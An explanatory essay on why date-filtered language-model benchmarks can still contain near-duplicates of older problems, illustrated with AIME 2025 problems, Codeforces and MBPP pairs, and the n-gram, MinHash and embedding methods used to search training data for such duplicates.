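# Recent but not new: test questions that pass a date filter and still repeat older problems

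## What a publication date shows about a test question

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and count the correct replies. The count is misleading if the questions were already in the model's training text. One popular safeguard is to use only questions that appeared after the developer stopped collecting that text. Mathematics and programming contests suit this well because their organisers publish hard questions every year or even every week. But a recently published question may restate one that somebody asked years earlier, and the model may have learned from the answer to the older question.

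One example comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in the United States. The first question of the 2025 contest, given in *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*, a wiki page on the contest mathematics site Art of Problem Solving, was to find the sum of all integer bases b > 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. The text was public by 7 February 2025, when zhoujef000 (2025) posted it to the same site's forum in *basic nt* ("nt" is short for number theory). *MathArena*, by Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), lists a question from the question-and-answer site Quora as a possible earlier version. The Quora question was in what bases b does b + 7 divide into 9b + 7 without any remainder.

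These are the same problem. In base b the digits 17 stand for one b and seven units, that is b + 7, and the digits 97 stand for 9b + 7. (The condition b > 9 is there because smaller bases have no digit 9.) So both questions ask when b + 7 divides 9b + 7, and one line of algebra settles the matter:

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

Since b + 7 divides 9(b + 7), it divides 9(b + 7) − 56 exactly when it divides 56. The divisors of 56 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14, 28 and 56. Since b > 9, b + 7 is at least 17, so it must be 28 or 56, which gives b = 21 or b = 49. In base 21 the two numbers are 28 and 196, and 196 = 7 × 28. In base 49 they are 56 and 448, and 448 = 8 × 56. The answer is 21 + 49 = 70.

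A model that had learned the Quora version would still have to translate the base notation, throw out the small solutions b = 1 and b = 7, and add the two that remain. But the main step, splitting off the 56, is the same in both versions, even though they share hardly any wording. A question is a near-duplicate if, as here, its solution follows with little or no change from the solution of an older question.

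Balunovic and colleagues give the Quora page's address but not its posting date, which is needed as much as the exam's date to show which text came first. The page's presence on the web also doesn't prove that any particular model trained on it. Still, the pair shows that two texts can share a solution while having almost no words in common.

### How live benchmarks use dates

A language model gets its abilities from its training data, an enormous body of text that developers gather largely from the web. The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, no more text was added. Contamination means that the training data contain test questions or material that gives away their answers. This happens easily. White, Dooley and colleagues (2025) explain in *LiveBench* that benchmark makers typically publish their questions on the internet and developers train on large parts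 of it, which makes scores too high.

A date filter allows only test questions published after a model's training cutoff, so nobody has to search the training data for the questions themselves and remove them. For example, if a developer stopped collecting text in December, questions first published in a February contest would pass. Outsiders can rarely search the data because they can rarely see it. Developers can, but Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiveCodeBench* that simple rephrasing is enough to get a question past a search for matching text. As newer models arrive with later cutoffs, older questions no longer pass the filter, so the method needs a live benchmark, one whose makers keep adding newly published questions.

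LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, applies the rule in its simplest form by scoring a model only on problems released after the model's cutoff. Jain's team collected 511 problems from contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded each contest's date as the problem's release date. A fair comparison of two models uses only problems released after both cutoffs, which can shrink the test considerably. For example, 349 of the 511 problems date from September 2023 or later. When a developer publishes no cutoff, the team uses the model's release date instead. Because a model normally comes out some time after its developer stops collecting text, this excludes a few usable problems but lets in no contaminated ones. The team also found that some models' scores dropped sharply on problems released after the cutoff, which suggests that the filter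 does remove some contaminated problems. Its stated purpose is limited to ensuring that the model has not seen "the exact problem" in training.

LiveBench, by White and colleagues, is broader, with 18 tasks that include mathematics, coding, word puzzles and reformatting tables. Some tasks use recent sources. A model might have to correct misspellings added to the abstracts of new research papers, or reorder the shuffled sentences of a plot summary for a film released since January 2024. The rest are harder versions of older tests. One is Web of Lies, in which the solver works out who is telling the truth from a chain of people who accuse or vouch for one another. Models had nearly mastered the original by October 2022, so for LiveBench the makers added misleading clues and asked about three people instead of one. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, and the makers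 keep the new ones private for a month.

A publication date means something different for each type. For a plot summary, it marks when some new content appeared, though a new film can retell an old novel. For Web of Lies, it marks when somebody last ran the program that writes the puzzles. A puzzle generated this morning is newer than any cutoff, but by design it closely resembles puzzles that have been on the web for years. The makers say openly which tasks are based on which. Both types were published after the cutoff, but that gives less assurance of novelty for a Web of Lies puzzle than for a plot summary.

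MathArena, the mathematics benchmark of Balunovic's group, relies less on the stated training cutoff. The group runs existing models on a contest's problems within hours, or at most a few days, after the contest takes place. A model released before the contest cannot have trained on its problems, even if the developer misstates or omits the cutoff. The public leaderboard shows a warning sign next to the result of any model released after the contest. By the time of the 2025 paper, the group had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

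The warning signs matter because readers mostly want to know about the newest models, which are the most likely to carry them. GPT-5 has the highest average in the paper's table for four contests with numerical answers, at 91.3%. OpenAI released it in August 2025, months after all four contests, so readers again have to rely on the developer's cutoff for that score.

### What follows from the dates

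The filter admits a test question only if it was published after the model's training cutoff. The training data contains nothing from after the cutoff, so it does not include the question as it appeared in that publication.

That inference is good, and it is useful because it rules out the simplest explanation of a high score, that the model learned the answer key to this very paper. People outside the developer usually can't rule that out for a static benchmark whose questions have been online for years.

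The publication date of q does not support the stronger conclusion people would like to draw, that no problem equivalent to q is in the training data. That conclusion depends on all the other texts the developer collected up to T, and q's date carries no information about them. If the Quora question was on the web in 2024, it was available to any developer with a cutoff at the end of that year, and the publication of AIME Problem 1 in February 2025 did not change that. Problem 1 still passes the filter, as would a new word-for-word translation of an old Hungarian problem.

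A stricter date filter does not help with questions that repeat older problems. A tester might require questions published a full year after the cutoff, or might follow MathArena and run the models within hours of the exam. Either step makes it more certain that the model never saw q, but leaves just as many older problems that q could repeat. That number grows with newer models, because a later cutoff adds to the problems their predecessors could have learned from.

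A test question can be fair even if the training data contained an equivalent problem. A student who has practised divisibility problems and then solves a new one has done what the exam is for. In an appendix, White and colleagues distinguish two things that people call contamination. One is the presence of the test questions themselves in the training data. The other is similarity between the training data and the test, which comes in degrees. At one extreme, a model trains on questions from the AMC (the easier contest that feeds into the AIME) and is then tested on the same questions with the answer choices reordered and the wording lightly edited. At the other, it trains on the 2023 exam and is tested on the 2024 one. They consider the second case fair, and most people would agree.

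LiveBench is not wholly free of the first kind. Some of its coding questions date from November 2023, and its AMC questions from that month were only lightly changed, so the LiveBench paper accepts that a limited part of the benchmark is probably contaminated for all recent models. The AIME example falls somewhere between the paper's two extremes. Its text is new and nobody edited an old paper to make it, yet it is much closer to its predecessor than one year's contest is to the next. A date filter cannot tell these cases apart because it uses only the date.

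### What the dates take for granted

Even the modest conclusion, that this text was not in the training data, needs more than a comparison of two dates.

A date filter depends on the developer's stated training cutoff being accurate. Outsiders cannot examine the training data to check it, and the developer may keep updating the model after release. Balunovic and colleagues concede that a company could in theory add a contest's problems to a closed model between the exam and their test. They think the risk is minimal because the gap is at most a few days, and current training pipelines take much longer than that to absorb new data. This seems right for a test run in the same week as the contest, but it does not apply to a model tested on the same problems half a year later.

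The model must also be unable to look up the answer during the test. A training cutoff limits what the model was trained on, but not what it can find through a web search. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena's later expansion, gives this as the reason for withholding web search on questions drawn from public research papers.

The publication date must also be the first date on which the text could have reached a developer. A contest date is a reasonable stand-in, but people propose and test the problems before the contest, and may need to translate them if it is international. For Math Kangaroo, which *Beyond Benchmarks* uses to test visual reasoning, the participating countries select the problems jointly, then each country translates them and adapts them to its own curriculum. If a draft or the problems from an early sitting appear online, the official date is too late.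 Organisers have a strong reason to prevent this, because a leak would spoil the contest for its human entrants, so for well-run contests this is probably the least worrying of these assumptions.

A correct contest date does not show that the problem-setter wrote the question afresh. If the setter copied it verbatim from an old book, its text may have been in the training data all along. Establishing that the text is new therefore requires knowing that the setter wrote it afresh, and establishing that the problem itself is new requires knowing a good deal more, namely that nobody else had already come up with it.

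Balunovic and colleagues believe that contest problems are original as well as recent. Organisers vet them for originality, they write, "ensuring that similar problems have not appeared previously". They go further when they compare MathArena with benchmarks whose makers alter the numbers or conditions in existing problems. They argue that these altered problems call on the same patterns of reasoning as the originals, whereas new contests bring entirely new problems that demand new high-level strategies. If that were so, the date would show that the text is new, and the organisers' vetting would show that the underlying problem is new too.

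But this is an empirical claim about how well the vetting works, and there are reasons to doubt that it works as well as "ensuring" suggests. Organisers vet to be fair to their contestants, so they try to avoid problems that some entrants will remember from a well-known competition or a popular training book. A Quora page that almost no contestant has read does no harm to the contest, so a committee has little reason to look for it, but a developer who gathers web text in bulk may well have collected it. Vetting that is adequate for contestants can therefore miss problems that a model has seen in training.

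Coincidence is also more likely than it sounds, at least for the easier problems. AIME Problem 1 belongs to a small family of questions about the bases b in which the two-digit number with digits 1 and c divides the one with digits m and c. The same algebra solves them all, by showing that b + c must divide (m − 1)c. In AIME Problem 1, m is 9 and c is 7, so b + c must divide 56. Letting m run from 2 to 9 and c from 1 to 9 produces just 72 questions, so two people who had the idea independently could easily choose the same one, without copying or carelessness. Only a search can show whether such coincidences are rare. When Balunovic's group searched the web for older versions of the 2025 problems, they found matches for AIME Problem 1 and at least one other.

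MathArena's makers now check the originality of questions themselves, at least in one part of the project. By May 2026 the leading model, GPT-5.5, was scoring 97% on that year's AIME, and they had turned to research mathematics for harder questions, which they drew each month from papers published the month before. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, a language model reads each source paper in full and judges whether the answer could reasonably be inferred from earlier work that the paper cites. If it could, the question is removed, however recent the paper. The check covers only cited work, so it would miss an equivalent earlier result that the paper's authors didn't know about.

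## Kinds of repetition, from reworded copies to shared techniques

MathArena checks whether an answer could reasonably be inferred from earlier work. That leaves open how much inference a question must require to count as new. Researchers who count duplicates have set different thresholds between copying an answer and working one out from scratch.

The most obvious kind of repetition is a reworded copy, which some papers call a rephrased sample. It asks the same thing as an older question in other words or another language. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises for beginners, asks for a function that sorts a dictionary (a set of names, each with a value attached) by value. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such exercises in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish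 that data. They found code in which a comment in Chinese describes the same task and one line of Python carries it out. The exercise would hardly be new to a model that had learned from this code. The two answers are still not interchangeable, because the one in MBPP lists the largest value first and the Chinese one lists the smallest first.

### Whether a program for one problem solves the other

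A programming contest site runs each submitted program on hidden inputs and accepts it if it gives the right outputs within a time limit. Researchers can therefore test whether two problems are similar by submitting a program accepted for one as a solution to the other, a test that mathematics contests lack.

Deng, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPRet*, built a scale on this idea. They wanted examples of duplicate problems for training search tools, and contestants who recognise an old problem in a new contest often point it out online. The team therefore gathered forum posts from two contest sites, Codeforces and Luogu, and narrowed them to about 5,000 candidates with keywords and a language model. Experienced competitive programmers then checked the candidates by hand and ended up with around 700 pairs. The scale has three levels:

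- Exact match: an accepted program for one problem passes the other without modification.
- Near match: the program passes after minor edits that someone unfamiliar with the second problem could reasonably make.
- Method match: the core idea and the approach are the same, but the programs differ in inessential details.

The team's example of a near match pairs "Passable Paths" from Codeforces with "Path Queries on Trees" from another site, CodeChef. Both describe a network of points without cycles and ask whether a single path can pass through every point in a given set without visiting any point twice. Only the CodeChef input begins with the number of test cases, so a program written for one problem would misread the first number of the other. Adding or removing an outer loop in the program fixes this, and a programmer could do that without understanding the problem. If adapting the program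 required understanding the second problem, the pair would be a method match at best.

The easy and hard versions of one Codeforces problem are an exact match on the literal wording of Deng's scale. In both, a cake has the shape of a regular polygon with some corners marked, and the solver may make non-crossing cuts between marked corners to get as many triangular pieces as possible. In the hard version, the solver may first mark up to y extra corners. The easy version sets y to 0 but still includes it in the input, so any program accepted for the hard version passes the easy one unchanged. However, someone who has solved only the easy version has not solved the hard one.

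Spiesberger's team prints a pair of problems that fits the description of a method match. In the first, from Codeforces, the points of a network are numbered from 1 to n, and two points are joined if the XOR of their numbers is prime. (XOR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ.) The task is to colour the points with as few colours as possible so that joined points never share a colour. The second, from Olmo 3's training data, has 54 points, and two are joined if the difference of their numbers is prime. Colouring each point by the remainder when its number is divided by 4 works for both. If two numbers have the same remainder, their difference and their XOR are both divisible by 4, so neither is prime. The programs would still differ, because the Codeforces problem needs fewer than four colours when n is very small.

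Exact and near matches are near-duplicates, like the AIME problem about bases and its Quora counterpart. Method matches are looser and cause most of the disagreement.

### What a model could learn from the older item

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if the two share an algorithmic core or logical structure, so that "learning to solve it suffices to solve the test item". In practice, their model judge, a language model that compares the two texts, counts a training item as a duplicate if the item states the same task or a more general one, or supplies the insight needed to solve the test problem.

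This definition applies only from training to test, which is the direction that matters for contamination. The pair counts if the hard cake problem is in the training data and the easy one is in the test, because the test item is then a special case of the training item, but it doesn't count if the two are swapped. Deng's wording makes the pair an exact match in either order. This suits contest organisers, who want to hear about any overlap, but is less helpful for judging whether a model had an advantage.

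The third ground, supplying the insight, is harder to apply. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the largest amount by which 0s outnumber 1s in any unbroken stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. Spiesberger's team paired it with a training item on finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, a textbook exercise with a well-known fast solution. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. The pair counts as a semantic duplicate, with the test item as a special case of the training item. But a programmer has to understand the string problem to think of this substitution, so the pair looks like a method match on Deng's scale.

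The colouring pair got the label "related", which the team uses for items that share a technique or insight without the training item covering the test problem. Related pairs don't count as semantic duplicates, so only the other pair does, although both are method matches by Deng's description. This is a little odd, because moving from differences to XOR seems no harder than noticing that a string of 0s and 1s can stand for a list of numbers, and is arguably easier.

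The two approaches also differ on time limits. A Codeforces problem gives a list containing each of the numbers from 1 to n once, and asks how many pairs of positions have entries whose product is divisible by the product of the positions. It is called the "hard version" only because n can be as large as 500,000, which requires a faster program. Spiesberger's team counts as its duplicate a training item that asks the same question about arbitrary lists of up to 100,000 numbers. The training item is mathematically more general, but a program that is fast enough for 100,000 numbers may be too slow for 500,000. The team says it is careful with such cases, since a special case sometimes needs a more efficient solution than the general problem, but it missed this one.

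A functional duplicate can have a wrong answer in the training data. For an MBPP exercise on the volume of a sphere, the paired training item is a function in a C-style language that multiplies (4/3) by π and the cube of the radius. In such languages 4/3 is integer division and gives 1, so the function returns three quarters of the correct volume. The training answer to the hard cake problem is also wrong. With corners 1, 2, 5 and 6 of an octagon marked and no extra corners allowed, one can cut at most two triangles, but the program in the training data prints four. Both items still meet the definition because learning to solve them would be enough to solve the test problems, even though learning to reproduce their training answers would not.

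The number of duplicates depends heavily on whether the definition covers more than reworded copies. A language model sorted by form 1,150 Codeforces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs that Spiesberger's team had accepted as duplicates. Near-verbatim restatements, paraphrases and translations into another human or programming language made up 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The largest group, at 63% and 43% respectively, consisted of different problem statements that the same algorithm solves.

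### AIME 2025 Problem 17

Mathematics questions have no program to resubmit, so the comparison has to rest on their solutions. Problem 17 of AIME 2025 is a good borderline case. (MathArena numbers the contest's two papers consecutively, so this is Problem 2 of the second paper.) It asks for the sum of all positive integers n such that n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9), according to Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME II Problems/Problem 2*.

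Balunovic and colleagues list a possible earlier version on the question-and-answer site Mathematics Stack Exchange, about positive integers n for which n + 3 divides n² + 27. They identify it only by its web address, which leaves out plus and minus signs. The plus signs here follow a University of Cambridge admissions practice question with the same numbers. They are the most likely reading, and the choice of signs matters very little.

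Both questions can be solved using the fact that dividing a polynomial f(n) by n − a leaves the remainder f(a). So if f has whole-number coefficients, n − a divides f(n) if and only if it divides the constant f(a).

For the AIME problem, n + 2 is n − (−2), so put n = −2 into the product:

3(−2 + 3)((−2)² + 9) = 3 × 1 × 13 = 39

So n + 2 must divide 39. Since n is positive, n + 2 is at least 3, which leaves 3, 13 and 39. These give n = 1, 11 and 37, which sum to 49.

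For the other question, put n = −3 into n² + 27:

(−3)² + 27 = 36

Since n + 3 divides 36 and is at least 4, it must be 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 or 36, so n is 1, 3, 6, 9, 15 or 33. If the divisor were n − 3, the constant would still be 36, because 3 and −3 have the same square. If the 27 had a minus sign before it, the constant would be −18. In each case, the solver uses the same technique of reducing the question to finding the divisors of a constant.

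The two problems are clearly a method match. They are not a near match, because they share neither a polynomial nor a constant, and the older answer doesn't help with the new question. It is unclear whether they meet the functional definition, because "learning to solve" the older question could mean two things. A student who has learned to substitute −3 and look at what remains can solve the AIME problem at once. A student who has learned only that n² + 27 equals (n − 3)(n + 3) + 36 has more work to do, and may not see where to begin with a product of three factors.

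The technique is common. OEIS's *Nonnegative integers n such that n^3-3 is divisible by n-3*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, traces its question to the first page of a 1970 problem book by Wacław Sierpiński. Art of Problem Solving's *2006 UNCO Math Contest II Problems/Problem 4* has another example, from a school contest. The AIME problem about bases also uses the technique.

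| Question | Condition | Substitute | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpiński, 1970 | n − 3 divides n³ − 3 | n = 3 | 24 |
| UNCO contest, 2006 | n² + 3 divides n⁴ − 3n² + 10 | n² = −3 | 28 |
| Cambridge practice question | n + 3 divides n² + 27 | n = −3 | 36 |
| AIME 2025 Problem 1 | b + 7 divides 9b + 7 | b = −7 | −56 |
| AIME 2025 Problem 17 | n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9) | n = −2 | 39 |

So two problems from the same year's AIME are method matches of each other, but nobody would say that one contaminates the other. Problem 1 is different because the Quora question uses the same two expressions. Problem 17 is more a standard exercise than a repeat. Deleting the Stack Exchange question from a model's training data would probably make no difference, since so many other texts teach the same thing.

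A problem that uses a familiar technique can still be hard. *2020 AIME II Problem 10*, on the mathematics teaching site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, asks when the sum of the first n cubes leaves remainder 17 on division by n + 5. The solver needs the formula for the sum of cubes, then substitutes n = −5 to find that n + 5 must divide 332. The remainder of 17 rules out every divisor up to 17, which leaves 83, 166 and 332. The solver must also reject 332, because it makes the sum of cubes even, and an even number cannot leave remainder 17 on division by 332. The site rates this problem's difficulty at 2710 and that of *2025 AIME II 第 2 题*, its entry for Problem 17, at 1890. Both are method matches of Sierpiński's exercise, so that label gives little indication of how much work remains.

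### Whether a practised technique spoils the test

Many people would see nothing wrong with these kinds of repetition. Contestants prepare for the AIME by working through old problems until they recognise a case like Problem 17 on sight, and the organisers expect them to. If an old exercise about n² + 27 contaminates the question for a model, it does so for every well-prepared student too. LiveBench's makers likewise accept practice on earlier exams. Much useful work also consists of applying a known method to a new case.

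There is some evidence that models do learn methods in this sense. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated which training documents most influenced the answers of two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For simple mathematical tasks, such as finding the slope of a line, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of one type. These documents often showed how to carry out the procedure, in formulas or in code, and usually did not contain the answer. This is evidence against the idea that the models were looking up stored solutions.

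This evidence is limited because the tasks were much simpler than an AIME problem, and the analysis covered only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from the models' training text. More importantly, the finding partly supports the other side. If models learn procedures from documents that demonstrate them, we would expect a model to solve Problem 17 after enough demonstrations, and its success is weak evidence that it can solve problems for which no demonstration exists.

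That matters because not everyone reads the scores as measures of practised skill. Problem 17 needs none of the new high-level strategies that Balunovic and colleagues expect new contests to demand, so a correct answer to it is not evidence of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, even if no copy of the problem existed before the exam.

The comparison with human contestants is also weaker than it looks. We know roughly how much a school student can have practised. If a student handles a technique well after a few dozen exercises, we can reasonably expect the student to learn another about as fast. A model may have seen thousands of variations, and outsiders usually don't know how many, so the same correct answer is much weaker evidence of how the model would handle something rare. Balunovic's team does find that models are stronger in algebra and number theory, where standard techniques often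 suffice, than in combinatorics and geometry.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider an objection to their own project, that developers may no longer need models that cope with unfamiliar problems because they can instead bring all common tasks within the range of the training data. The team accepts this as a legitimate aim but makes two replies. First, evaluators who adopt it should say openly that they have given up machine learning's usual assumption of a strict separation between training and test data. Second, filling the gaps between known examples, even perfectly, may not amount in practice to handling cases outside their range. I find the first reply hard to resist because it only requires evaluators to be open about their assumptions. The second is a conjecture about future uses, and how true it is will depend on how unusual those uses are.

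Practice on similar tasks can also distort comparisons between models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examine what happens when developers use knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, for instance by adding exercises of the same type. They distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves and do not regard it as malpractice. But they argue that developers do it to different degrees, so one model may beat another merely because it has had more practice. They propose giving every model the same task-relevant training just before the test. When they did this, much of the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones disappeared.

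Where to draw the line depends on what someone wants to claim with the score. If the claim is that a model will do well on next year's AIME, method matches are not a problem, because next year's paper will also be full of standard techniques. Even near-duplicates do little harm to that forecast, provided the next paper contains about as many. Claiming that one model reasons better than another requires that both have had similar practice, which a date filter does not establish. Claiming that a model can find a method nobody has shown it requires excluding every method match, which would remove Problem 17 and probably a good part of any AIME paper.

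## Searching older material for near-duplicates

Excluding near-duplicates or method matches from a test requires searching a lot of older material. Spiesberger's team compared each test problem with about 350 million pieces of text from Olmo 3's training data, although they took only a 1% sample of the largest part. Their Codeforces test set has 468 problems, which makes more than 160 billion pairs. That is too many for people to read, and running a capable language model on every pair would cost far too much. In practice, a cheaper method first narrows the pairs to a short list, and any duplicate it misses never reaches the more careful methods.

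### Matching words and characters

The methods that need the least computation look for copied text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. To test for n-gram overlap, a program looks up each of the question's n-grams in an index of the older texts and reports any match. OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared string of 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

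Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, grade questions instead of sorting them into two groups. They take a 50-character string starting at each word of the question and calculate

η = (number of these strings that occur in the older text) / (number of these strings)

A question counts as clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. The main advantage of such methods is speed. One team indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, in 50 days on a single machine. Counting how often a short string occurs in that text takes less than half a second, and anyone can do it through a web page.

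Two questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, show how quickly rewording removes the overlap. Yang's team found one in the test and the other in the part intended for training:

- How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?
- How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?

The answer to both is 81. One way to measure their overlap is the Jaccard similarity. If A is the set of n-grams in one text and B the set in the other, it is the number of n-grams in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

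J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Each question has nine words, counting "three-digit" and "3-digit" as one word each. The two questions share five words (how, many, positive, are, 11) and use 13 different words between them, so J for single words is 5/13, or about 0.38. Each question has eight two-word runs, and only "how many" occurs in both, so J falls to 1/15, or about 0.07. They share no run of three words, so J is zero for runs of three or more. The longest string they share is the word "positive" with a space on either side, ten characters in all.

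A nine-word question contains no run of 13 words, so a 13-gram rule would miss even a perfect copy unless the program made an exception for short texts. Matching shorter runs would catch such copies but raise more false alarms. In one of Yang's examples, two quite different questions on group theory (a branch of algebra) match because both have the same four multiple-choice options, "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

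Calculating J for every pair in a large collection would be slow, so developers often estimate it with a technique called MinHash. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same n-gram. The program applies it to all the n-grams in a text and keeps only the smallest number. Among all the n-grams that occur in either of two texts, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two texts keep the same number exactly when the n-gram with the smallest number occurs in both, and the chance of this is J. The program repeats this with, for example, 100 different hash functions, and the share of times the two texts agree is an estimate of J. MinHash still compares only wording. For the two questions about multiples of 11, using runs of two words, the numbers would agree about seven times in 100. A typical filter requires a J of about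 0.8 to count two texts as near-duplicates, so it would keep both questions.

Judging by what they publish, developers nevertheless rely mainly on wording. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the documentation of nine models from seven developers. Every method the developers named compares text literally, and those that use n-grams use lengths of 10 to 20 tokens. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 also mentions a check on meaning but does not explain how it works.

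### Comparing meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. To search for older versions of a question, a program embeds the question and all the older texts, then ranks the texts by their cosine with the question. This is practical even for large collections. Spiesberger's team embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two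 days on eight graphics processors.

A ranking does not show which of the texts are duplicates. The simplest rule is to flag everything above a fixed cosine, and Yang and colleagues tested how well this works on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. For each of three subjects they took 100 pairs consisting of a question and a reworded copy, and 100 random pairs. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged pairs that are real copies) and recall R (the share of real copies that the method flags):

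F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On this test, a perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, one embedding model scored 0.985 on English rewordings of questions in abstract algebra and sociology, and 0.805 in US history. On Chinese translations, the same model scored 0.179, 0.020 and zero. A multilingual model scored at least 0.939 on the translations but only 0.111 on the English rewordings in US history.

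No single similarity threshold suits every subject, because questions in some subjects are much more alike than in others. Yang's team found that a threshold of 0.8 works for abstract algebra but misses reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flags many unrelated algebra questions. Two questions can have similar vectors because they share a topic, even if solving one would not help with the other.

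*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from computer security. A test question asks what could go wrong if a developer uses the operator == to compare two strings in a security check. The embedding search matched it, with a cosine similarity above 0.75, to a training item that asks how == differs from === in JavaScript. Both are about comparison operators, but the training item does not answer the test question.

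Most of the work of this team, at the technology company Cisco, concerned a language model for security specialists. While preparing it, they searched ten public training collections for benchmark questions. They flagged a question if more than half of its tokens lined up with a retrieved text in an 8-gram comparison, or if its cosine with a training item was at least about 0.8. They also had a language model check matches from the embedding search. The results for three of the pairings illustrate the range:

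| Benchmark and training collection | Flagged by n-grams | Flagged by embeddings | Left after the model's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) in OpenOrca | 0.08% | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| HumanEval (short Python tasks) in Tülu 3 | 0% | 100% | 46.3% |
| MATH in Open-Platypus | 42.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

In the first row, the embedding search flagged nearly the whole benchmark, but the check confirmed hardly any of the matches. School word problems resemble one another, and a collection of four million prompts will contain something similar to almost any of them. Part of the drop may also be because the model checked only a subset of the matches, as the team describes it. The last row is a useful control because Open-Platypus openly includes questions from MATH, and there the embedding search and the check agree well. The n-gram figure in that row is strangely low, because a search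 for exact copies found 97.8% of the questions and an n-gram search should find every exact copy. The team warns that its results are sensitive to settings such as n-gram length, and this seems to be an example.

Spiesberger's team had a language model judge whether each pair was a semantic duplicate, and measured the share of duplicates at each level of cosine similarity. The share was under 1% below about 0.35, rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60 to 85% above 0.8. So a threshold of 0.8 would still let in many false matches and would miss all the duplicates between 0.4 and 0.8. The exact numbers apply to one embedding model and two programming benchmarks, and another embedding model might need quite different thresholds.

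### Training a retriever on known duplicates

A general-purpose embedding model learns from many kinds of text that people consider similar, most of which are not contest problems. Deng and colleagues therefore trained retrievers specifically for contest problems. A retriever takes one problem and fetches the most similar ones from a collection.

The first stage of the training uses problems with their solutions, 38,000 problems and 2.9 million programs in all. The aim is to place each problem near its own correct programs and far from those for other problems. A standard loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) for this purpose is

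loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between a problem and one of its own programs, the sum runs over the programs for all the problems in the current batch, and the constant τ sets how much small differences matter. The loss approaches zero as the problem's own program becomes much closer to it than the rest. Many problems have several correct programs, so Deng's version uses their average similarity to the problem and adds a penalty if some are much closer than others. The team also randomly hides parts of the problem statements, such as sample inputs and input format descriptions, so the model cannot rely on them to tell problems apart.

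The second stage teaches the model to match problems with each other. It uses about 490 of the duplicate pairs that the team had collected from forum discussions, together with some 7,600 pairs in which a volunteer had simplified a problem statement, often while translating it into Chinese. Each training example consists of a problem, its partner, and a third problem that looks similar but is different. To find the third problem, the team took the ten nearest neighbours according to an existing embedding model and picked one at random, after a language model had confirmed that it was not really equivalent. The loss is

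loss = max(0, s⁻ − s⁺ + α)

where s⁺ is the similarity to the partner, s⁻ is the similarity to the third problem, and α is a margin. Suppose that α is 0.2. If the partner has a cosine of 0.7 and the other problem 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and training pushes the two further apart. Once the partner reaches 0.8 and the other stays at 0.6, the loss is zero and the example has no more effect. In this way the model practises on exactly the cases that confuse a general embedding model.

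Deng's team tested the models on 168 problems with 202 known duplicates hidden among about 10,900 problems. The score, NDCG@10, depends on how high the duplicates rank in the first ten results. For a problem with one duplicate, it is 100 if the duplicate comes first, 63 if it comes second, 29 if it comes tenth, and zero if it is not in the top ten. The best general-purpose model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, averaged 56.6. A larger version of it averaged 53.2, and the other general-purpose models all averaged less than 37. After both stages of training, Qwen3-Embedding-4B's score rose to 74.3, and the score of a smaller model made for code rose from 45.3 to 60.1.

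The first stage alone made both models worse at finding duplicates, with scores of 41.1 and 38.7. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because matching a problem to code requires attention to implementation details, while matching it to another problem depends on the general idea. The improvement must come from the second stage, in which a few hundred duplicates and a few thousand simplified statements seem to have been enough. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two kinds of data, so it is unclear how much the duplicates contributed.

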